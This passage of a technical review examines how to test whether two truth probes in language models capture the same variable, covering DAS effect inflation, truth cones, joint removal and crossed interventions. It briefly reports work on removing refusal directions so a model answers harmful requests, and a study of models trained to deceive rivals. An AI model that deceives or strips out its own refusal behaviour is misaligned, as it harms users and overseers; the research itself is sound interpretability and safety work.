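Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks about grammar, sentiment, facts and names. They first trained DAS on the last activation before the output. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the effect grows, until the desired answer is almost certain. The effect of DAS significantly exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task they analysed, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times $T$, depending on the model.

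They then trained again from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, to the squared distance from $T$. The effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3%, so most of the excess comes from the objective rather than from directions that capture the variable better. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle $\theta$ was 80°, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3. Before any training, the angle predicted the largest effect in each model to within a median of 2% to 6%.

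Another feature that opposes the variable could also produce an excess. Some of the grammar pairs change the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"), and the change of noun might push the answer in the opposite direction. But the excess was about the same on pairs that change only the number. Testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess either, because a shift that all pairs share carries over to new ones.

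In the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside the network. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch to one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small (median 4% of $T$), but one in ten was above 43%.

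Much of the excess depends on attention, which moves information between token positions in a transformer. On a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 $T$, while swapping along the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 $T$. For half of the pairs, the swap increased attention from the last word to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 $T$. Across all places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but preserved 90% of the whole-state effect.

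Difference-of-means directions did not have this problem. Excluding the task with names, their summed effect inside the network was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. A direction halfway between the mean gradient and the difference of means reached 2.11 times, even without training. Inflated effects are therefore less of a concern when swapping values to compare two difference-of-means truth probes than when comparing two DAS directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test truth, steering or ablation, so their figures do not apply to those experiments.

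An objective that seeks large effects can make one variable look like two. When the difference-of-means direction is at 80° to the output's gradient, the direction with the largest effect has more than three times the effect of the difference-of-means direction, although both come from the same change in truth. The objective can also make two different variables look similar. If truth and plausibility move the activation in perpendicular directions, both nearly perpendicular to the gradient of one output, the DAS direction for each would lie about halfway to that gradient. The two DAS directions would then have a cosine of about 0.5 and strong effects on the same answer. Training both with a squared error that targets the effect of whole-state patching means that the objective no longer favours directions just because they are closer to the gradient.

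### CausalGym again, and a reporting check

These results change how to read the CausalGym benchmark, on which DAS scored far above the probes. The benchmark also includes whole-state patching as a baseline, and DAS exceeded it in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, with a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every size. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the objective, because nearly all of it was excess over whole-state patching in the same region on their rebuilt maps of the tasks.

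They also found an error in the benchmark's released code, which passes the token positions of the base and source inputs in the wrong order. The error affects results on 19 of the 29 tasks. With it corrected, the scores for difference of means and the probes rose nearly to those of whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored higher than every other method. The published gaps between DAS and the probes, including the gap for Pythia-6.9B, are therefore probably too large.

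Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives more.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the model uses that place.

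In every case, they recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients.

When two truth probes are compared, the whole-state patch used as a reference should have the same input pairs, location and output contrast as the swaps along the probes. Suppose swapping along A has 0.9 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along B has 2.5 times the effect. This gap doesn't show that the probes read different variables, because much of B's effect is not something the model produces from these inputs. Equal ratios wouldn't show that the probes read the same variable either, since the ratio measures the size of an effect and not which variable causes it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, at 141% against 124%.

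### Activations that no input produces

Grant and colleagues' circle example showed how a swap can produce an unnatural activation. They also measured how unnatural the edited activations were in practice for three methods: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

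Their worked example concerns adding a difference of means. In terms of truth, suppose the activations of true statements are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those of false statements $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The next layer has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

$$0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5,\qquad h_2-0.5,\qquad h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4.$$

The model answers TRUE if any unit is active. True statements activate the first or the second unit, false statements activate none, and no real statement activates the third.

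The difference of means is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$. Adding it to the second false statement activates the first unit, as some true statements do. Adding it to the first false statement gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$, which activates only the third unit, and that unit plays no part in the model's ordinary judgments. The answer changes to TRUE in both cases. The average true activation, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,0)$, activates no unit, so moving an activation to a class average is not automatically safe.

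Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates such a hidden pathway, though which label applies depends on the claim being tested. A departure can also have no effect in one context and change the answer in another. When they added a context signal to the example, the edited activation led to a third answer once the signal passed 0.75. Without the edit, that answer would require a signal of 1.

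Moving activations along either probe's direction could make the model output TRUE, but one edit might act through the units the model usually uses and the other through a normally inactive unit. The probes could then appear to capture the same variable when they do not. A single variable could also look like two if the experimenter pushes further along one probe's direction and only that larger push activates the extra unit. To guard against both errors, the experimenter can keep each edited value within the range it takes on real statements, record which later units the edit activates, and repeat the comparison in several contexts.

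Grant and colleagues add a loss term to the DAS search that penalises the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In the Boundless DAS experiment on price bounds, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, directions that kept activations closer to the natural distribution also transferred better to new classes. However, closeness does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. In the three-coordinate network, the swap along $v$ moves the activation less far than replacing the whole activation does, but it still activates the dormant coordinate.

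### Many explanations that pass the same test

An IIA of 1 can be consistent with more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could search every group of neurons for the intermediate steps of two candidate programs. They found 159 distinct mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each program. Across networks of different widths, the median number of these perfect mappings rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

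Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer mappings, up to about four gates. These networks are tiny and their tasks have only two binary inputs, so we can infer little from the counts about the number of alternatives in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues see no demonstrated reason why the problem should disappear in larger networks.

If two searches for a truth variable end in different places, both with perfect scores, they may have found the same variable twice or two variables that the test cannot distinguish. Simplicity cannot determine which, because many of the competing explanations in these experiments were equally simple. A better control is to run an intervention for which the two candidates predict different answers, such as inserting the value of a false statement that Alice believes.

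The search has almost unlimited freedom if it can use any invertible transformation of the activations, not only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any program and any network that solves the same task, some such transformation matches the two. The proof makes a few more assumptions, chiefly that each layer's activation still identifies the input and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Intuitively, a flexible enough transformation can recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the program would answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the later layers give that answer.

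Their experiments used the task with names and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear transformation, the IIA was almost perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a rotation, it came close to that only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The theorem guarantees only that a matching transformation exists, not that a search will find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In these experiments, though, the scores were measured on held-out pairs.

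Sutter and colleagues conclude that a successful swap is informative only when combined with an assumption about how models encode information. A nonlinear search could make almost any two truth-like variables appear to control the answer, or find a separate "truth variable" on every run. The theorem doesn't apply if the comparison is restricted to single directions, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects even there. A useful control for both kinds of search is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If two directions agree as well in that copy as in the trained model, their agreement comes from the method.

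## Setting two truth directions against each other

Running the same intervention on each of two probes and comparing the results isn't enough to show that they capture the same variable, because the effects can match due to how the experimenter found the directions. An experimenter can also act on both directions in a single run, for example by removing both, or by moving the activation along one and reading it along the other. One study found several perpendicular "truth directions" in a single model, which shows why such tests are needed.

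### Five perpendicular directions for one answer

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked Qwen and Gemma models whether simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" were true, allowing only the answers "Yes" and "No". They then searched for up to five perpendicular unit vectors that each control the answer. All combinations of these vectors with nonnegative weights form a *truth cone*. The method comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find directions that make a model refuse requests.

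Training adjusts each vector $v$ by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{add}}=-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{false}}\log P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{add }v),$$

$$L_{\text{ablate}}=-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{true}}\log\big[1-P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{remove }v)\big],$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0\,\Vert\,p_v\big).$$

The first loss is low if adding $v$ makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements. The second is low if removing $v$ makes it answer "No" to true ones. The third uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare 30-token replies to unrelated instructions with and without the edit. It is low if the edit hardly changes them. Training applies the losses to the vectors and to random combinations of them.

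Yu and colleagues tested a cone by drawing 64 random directions from it and removing each one at every layer and token. The table shows the answer switching rate, the percentage of correctly answered prompts that the model answers wrongly after the removal.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
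| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions control truth in the better models. They suggest that the vectors correspond to different components of factual reasoning, such as certainty or the subject of the statement.

But a single variable would also produce a cone. Suppose the log odds of "Yes" depend on the sum of five coordinates, so the gradient is $g=(1,1,1,1,1)$, with length 2.24. A unit step along any one coordinate raises the log odds by 1, and a unit step along any combination with nonnegative weights raises them by between 1 and 2.24. These combinations form a cone spanned by five perpendicular directions, yet the later layers use only one number, the sum. Perpendicular directions with the same effect on one output are therefore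 weak evidence for several variables. This model doesn't explain switching rates of 100%, however, because removing one axis would, to first order, take away only a fifth of the effect of truth on the answer.

Yu and colleagues also compared the cone's vectors with the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, one vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, and the others had cosines of about 10⁻⁹. They interpret this as evidence that the difference of means captures only one facet of truth. However, two random directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of around 0.017, so values this close to zero probably come from a constraint in the training procedure.

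### Letting "No" mean true

In all the prompts that Yu and colleagues list, the answer is "Yes" for true statements and "No" for false ones. A direction that only promotes "Yes" would therefore satisfy all the losses. Adding it to a false statement would produce "Yes", and removing it from a true one would produce "No". It would also leave the unrelated replies nearly unchanged, because few general instructions call for a yes-or-no answer.

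Some evidence suggests that the directions affect more than one particular word. The switching rate hardly changed when the models had to answer "true" or "false" instead. When their answers were unrestricted, the edited models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". A direction for assent in general would explain this just as well as a direction for truth, because the affirmative word always went with true statements.

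The effect was strongest at the last token, just before the model answers, and at 60% to 75% of the model's depth, which also fits an answer direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that learned truth directions change when the prompt asks whether a statement is correct and ends with "Answer:". Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, but removing the word "Answer" gave directions close to those learned from bare statements. A probe trained on activations at the last token may therefore partly read the answer the model is about to give.

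To separate truth from assent, the experimenter can swap the meanings of Yes and No, for example with the instruction "Answer No if the statement is true and Yes if it is false." The experimenter does not retrain the direction. The table shows the expected result of pushing a false statement's activation towards "true".

| What the direction carries | Usual code | Reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "No" becomes "Yes" | "Yes" becomes "No" |
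| Assent, or the word "Yes" | "No" becomes "Yes" | "Yes" stays "Yes" |

This works only if the unedited model follows the reversed instruction, so the test should include only statements that the model answers correctly under both codes. Yu and colleagues tried other answer words but did not reverse the code, so their results don't settle whether the cones represent truth.

Another option is to have the model answer with arbitrary letters. In the game with allies and rivals from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, some prompts contain a code for the secret bit, such as "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1". The letters and their meanings change from prompt to prompt, so a preference for one letter can't be mistaken for a preference for one answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used the letters X and Y when asking models whether their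 own answers were correct, then swapped their meanings and averaged the results. Neither study used its letters to test truth cones.

### Removing both directions

If two directions pass the answer-word control, the next step is to remove them separately and together. Take a true statement with readings $a=1$ along A and $b=1$ along B. Removing a direction sets its reading to 0, which is the midpoint between true and false. Let $z$ be the log odds of TRUE over FALSE. Four simple models differ in how $z$ depends on the readings:

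- One shared variable: both probes read the same variable $t$, and $z=2t$.
- Two parts that add: $z=a+b$.
- Two backups, either of which is enough: $z=2\,\mathrm{sign}(a+b)$, where $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$.
- Two variables that are both necessary: $z=2ab$. For instance, $a$ could be truth and $b$ a request for an honest answer.

The last two columns of the table give the change in $z$ when the experimenter lowers A's reading by 1, first with B intact and then with B removed.

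| Model | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Push along A, B intact | Push along A, B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Two that add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Two backups | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Both necessary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, removing A has the same effect as removing B, so matching effects of single removals can't show that two probes share a variable. Single removals also can't distinguish a pair of backups from two unused directions, because $z$ stays at 2 in both cases, but removing both directions can.

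The interaction measures how far the two removals overlap:

$$I=z_{\text{intact}}-z_{\text{without }A}-z_{\text{without }B}+z_{\text{without both}}.$$

The interaction between removing A and removing B is 2 for one shared variable, 0 for two variables that add and −2 for two that back each other up. It is also 2 when both variables are necessary, so the four removal conditions together can't distinguish that case from a shared variable. Steering can distinguish them, because after B is removed, a push along A still works if the variable is shared but not if both variables are necessary. With a shared variable, the push moves that same variable away from 0 again.

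When the two directions aren't perpendicular, removing one and then the other doesn't remove both. If A $=(1,0)$, B $=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the activation is $(1,1)$, removing A gives $(0,1)$, and then removing B gives $(-0.48,\,0.36)$, which has a component along A again. To remove both, the experimenter has to delete the plane that A and B span. Pushing along A after removing B also partly restores B's reading. If B has to stay at zero, the push should use only the part of A that is perpendicular to B.

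The removals also have to erase the information they target. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that removing one probe's direction left the model's answers unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the secret bit perfectly. Removing two directions at layer 32 reduced the new probe's score to 0.60, still above the 0.58 expected by chance with that procedure. At layer 24, the score stayed at or above 0.91 even with eight directions removed. A joint removal would therefore have been as hard to interpret as a single one.

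Results on refusal resemble two rows of the table. Wollschläger and colleagues removed several directions at once from Gemma 2 2B and measured how often it then answered harmful requests. When the directions had been trained not to affect each other, each additional removal raised this rate, so they behaved like parts that add. Removing four or more of them raised it above the rate for removing the difference-of-means direction alone. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers worked no better than removing one, so those directions behaved more like copies of one variable.

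Two directions whose effects add can still be copies of one variable, as in the earlier model that writes truth into two coordinates. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that training all their directions to produce the same target replies may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. Removing two directions together shows how the later layers combine them, but determining whether both carry truth requires examining their effects on other outputs.

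### Moving along one direction and reading along the other

A crossed test pushes the activation along direction A and reads it along direction B, at a later layer or in a later sentence. The reading is taken later because, at the same place, a push along A changes B's reading by geometry alone unless the directions are perpendicular. A single shared variable implies $E_{AA}E_{BB}=E_{AB}E_{BA}$, where $E_{PQ}$ is the change in Q's later reading after a push along P, as explained for the experiment by Schouten and colleagues, who pushed and read along the same direction. The table adds a case in which the influence runs only one way. All numbers are invented and give falls in percentage points.

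| Model | Push A, read A | Push A, read B | Push B, read A | Push B, read B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Two separate variables | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B's variable computed from A's | 12 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The products are equal in the first row, $12\times6=9\times8=72$, and unequal in the others. In the last row, an experimenter who pushed only along A would see B's reading fall and might conclude that the two probes share a variable, but the push along B shows that they don't. This pattern could occur if A reads whether a statement is true and B reads the answer the model is about to give.

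The test can also remove a direction instead of pushing along it. Two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Wollschläger and colleagues, who introduced the term, measure expression by the cosine between the activation and the direction. They first trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because the nonlinear layers in between mix the two. They then added a loss term that penalises such changes, and found several directions that hardly affected each other and still controlled refusal.

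They conclude that refusal involves several independent mechanisms. For truth probes, independence is useful but doesn't settle how many variables there are. Suppose two parts of a model each computed truth from the same input words and wrote it into the activation. Removing one copy would leave the other intact, so the two directions would be independent even though they carry the same variable. Dependence is just as ambiguous, since it also occurs when the model computes one variable from another.

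### Two effect profiles and a margin

To test whether two truth probes capture the same variable, a study could remove both directions together, measure several outputs and set a criterion for equivalence. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all three. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered along four probes but compared only the sizes of their average effects, and Ying and colleagues compared 15 directions but on only one output contrast.

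The steering experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closest to setting two truth directions against each other. It steered one model along the ally-only direction and the direction from the mixed prompts, at five layers and many doses. The cosine between the directions was about 0.6 at layer 32, so one is not the other with its sign reversed. On prompts where the bit was 1, switching from a negative to a positive push at layer 24, each 0.46 times the activation's typical length, raised the share of truthful answers by 98 percentage points with the ally-only direction and by 43 with the other. At twice that dose, both directions controlled the answer completely, so their effects looked identical. The experiment did not keep results for individual prompts, so it can't show whether the two directions changed the same answers.

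A full comparison would start with a written plan that fixes the layer, the tokens, the inputs, the outputs and the size of the push. Calibrating the pushes would put both probes on a common scale. The inputs should include cases where likely rival variables take different values.

Lu shows how much it matters to test cases where correctness and the model's own judgement disagree. In four models, the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers seemed to be a correctness direction. Lu then tested it on correct answers that the model rejected when asked, and on wrong answers that the model endorsed. In all eight tests on a different kind of question from the training data, the direction ranked the wrong, endorsed answers higher, so it tracked the model's judgement rather than correctness. Lu only read the activations and did not intervene. But the two variables usually agree on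 ordinary questions, so an intervention that used only such questions could easily miss the difference.

Let $\Delta^A_k(s)$ be the change in output contrast $k$ on input $s$ after a calibrated step along A. A simple measure of the distance between two effect profiles is

$$D(A,B)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\big(\Delta^A_k(s)-\Delta^B_k(s)\big)^2}{\tfrac12\sum\Delta^A_k(s)^2+\tfrac12\sum\Delta^B_k(s)^2}},$$

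with sums over all inputs and contrasts. It is 0 for identical profiles, 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. If B's effects are all half of A's, it is 0.63. The experimenter should therefore also report the best common scale factor.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) compares two directions for the language of a model's replies, using edits of equal size. One direction switched English replies to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the other in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. The first direction was about twice as effective both times, which is what we would expect if both directions move a single variable, but two averages are far too few to establish this.

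Random directions serve as a baseline, and effects smaller than theirs can't be evidence that two probes capture the same variable. A random direction with no effect has a distance of 1.41 from every probe that has an effect.

To estimate the ceiling on agreement, the experimenter splits each probe's training data in half at random, trains one copy on each half and measures the distance between the two copies. Two different probes can't be expected to agree better than two copies of the same probe. The experimenter should also measure the distance between A and B using copies trained on half the data, because training on less data gives noisier directions. Both halves need the same mix of prompts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with different system prompts, were both perfectly accurate when the model spoke to an ally. On the same rival prompts, one scored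 an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The last item in the plan is a margin of equivalence, the largest excess over the ceiling that still counts as "the same". The experimenter has to choose it before seeing the results, as Steele and colleagues did with their 30% limit. There is no standard value, and the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace one probe with the other in a safety monitor will need a narrower margin than someone mapping the model's representations.

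### An invented comparison, from effects to verdict

Suppose A is a difference-of-means probe trained on statements about cities, and B is a logistic probe trained on comparisons of numbers. The plan sets a margin of 0.10 and includes a second run in which B's calibrated step follows B's pattern instead of its weights. All numbers in this example are invented. The table gives average changes in log odds. The distances below use only these averages to keep the arithmetic short, but a real comparison would use every input separately.

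| Output contrast | A | B | B, along its pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE over FALSE | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| "No" over "Yes", when "No" means true | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Good advice over bad | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Common" over "rare", when asked how often people write such a sentence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Formal over informal wording | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Of 200 random directions, 95% have effects between −0.2 and 0.2 on each contrast, so the agreement on formal wording is uninformative. Both probes pass the answer-word control because their steps promote "No" when "No" means true.

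The squared differences between A and B add up to 0.68. The squared effects add up to 7.54 for A and 7.48 for B, so

$$D(A,B)=\sqrt{0.68/7.51}=0.30.$$

Two copies of A have a distance of 0.06 and two copies of B a distance of 0.10, so the average ceiling is 0.08. The distance between A and B exceeds this ceiling by 0.22. Resampling the inputs and the splits gives a 90% confidence interval for the excess of 0.16 to 0.28, which is entirely above the margin, so steps along the two probes' own directions have different effects.

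Nearly all the difference comes from the question about how common a sentence is. Without that question, the distance would be 0.08, no larger than the ceiling, and the experimenter would have declared the probes equivalent.

In the second run, the distance falls to $\sqrt{0.07/7.15}=0.10$. With the same ceiling, the excess is 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06. The whole interval lies below the margin, so the probes count as equivalent when B's step follows its pattern. This match is evidence about the model because A and B were trained on different data. If they had been trained on the same statements, B's pattern would be almost the same direction as A by construction.

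The joint tests also suggest that A and B capture the same variable. Before any edit, the log odds of TRUE are on average 4.0 higher on true statements than on false ones. Removing A reduces this gap to 1.5, removing B reduces it to 1.7, and removing both reduces it to 1.4, while removing two random directions leaves it at 3.9. If the separate effects of A and B added, removing both would take the gap to −0.8. The interaction is $4.0-1.5-1.7+1.4=2.2$, because the second removal adds almost nothing to the first. This could also happen if A and B captured two different variables that were both necessary. But a step along A raises the log odds of TRUE by 1.9 after B is removed, nearly as much as the 2.0 with B intact, which counts against that explanation.

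A and B capture the same variable, to within the chosen margin, on these inputs and outputs. A step along B's direction also changes how common the model rates a sentence, so B's direction is suitable for reading the variable, but setting it requires B's pattern. The remaining gap of 1.4 means that the model also distinguishes true from false statements in some way that neither probe captures.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

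Suppose the experimenter had tested only 20 inputs and found an excess of 0.08, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.25. The difference isn't statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 0.22, the difference found in the larger experiment. A small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference, whether or not there is one. The result supports sameness only if the whole interval lies below the margin, and an interval that straddles the margin leaves the question undecided.

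A precise comparison can mislead too if the intervention had little chance of working. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared models that learned through rewards to deceive rivals with models that were only instructed to do so. Ablation and small pushes showed no difference between them, but the bit was still readable after the ablation, and the pushes didn't change either kind's answers. The paper therefore describes the result as a failure to reproduce an earlier difference, "not demonstrated equivalence". Two inert truth probes would also match, but intervening on either would have no more effect than intervening on a random direction.

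### When removal, steering and swapping disagree

The three kinds of intervention can lead to different conclusions even about a single direction. In Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav found that pushing along the language direction at layer 18 reduced the proportion of Chinese characters in the replies from 89% to 0.3%, and pushes worked across a broad range of layers. A random push of the same length had almost no effect in a similar test. Removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the proportion close to 89%, and only removal at the last layer reduced it substantially, to about 18%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful way to steer a broader representation of language, which may be spread over other directions.

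Before interpreting such a pattern, it helps to measure how much the output changes separately from whether it changes as predicted. *Pretty Linear Liars* does this for swaps with a measure called "causal operativity", which counts any shift in the output and so can distinguish a direction with no influence from one with the wrong influence. In the table below, "no change" means no more change than random directions cause.

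| Removal | Steering | Swapping | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Change | The output depends on the direction. Which variable it carries is still open. |
| No change | Change | Change | A backup replaces the direction, or the removal left the variable readable. If whole-state patching at the same place has no effect, the push and the swap may be using a dormant pathway. |
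| No change | Change | No change | Real inputs hardly vary along the direction, and the push goes beyond their range. |
| Change | No change | No change | The removal moves the value much further than the push or the swap does. Setting the value to its midpoint is a fairer test. |
| Change | Change | No change | The output depends on the direction, but its value is the same on true and false statements, as with a constant preference for "Yes". |
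| Change | No change | Change | The push is too short, or it has opposite effects on different inputs that cancel in the average. |
| No change | No change | Change | Only the swap moves the value far enough to flip the answer. Log odds may reveal smaller effects of the other two. |
| No change | No change | No change | The model does not use the direction for this output, or all three edits are too weak. Moving the activation along the probe's pattern may still work. |
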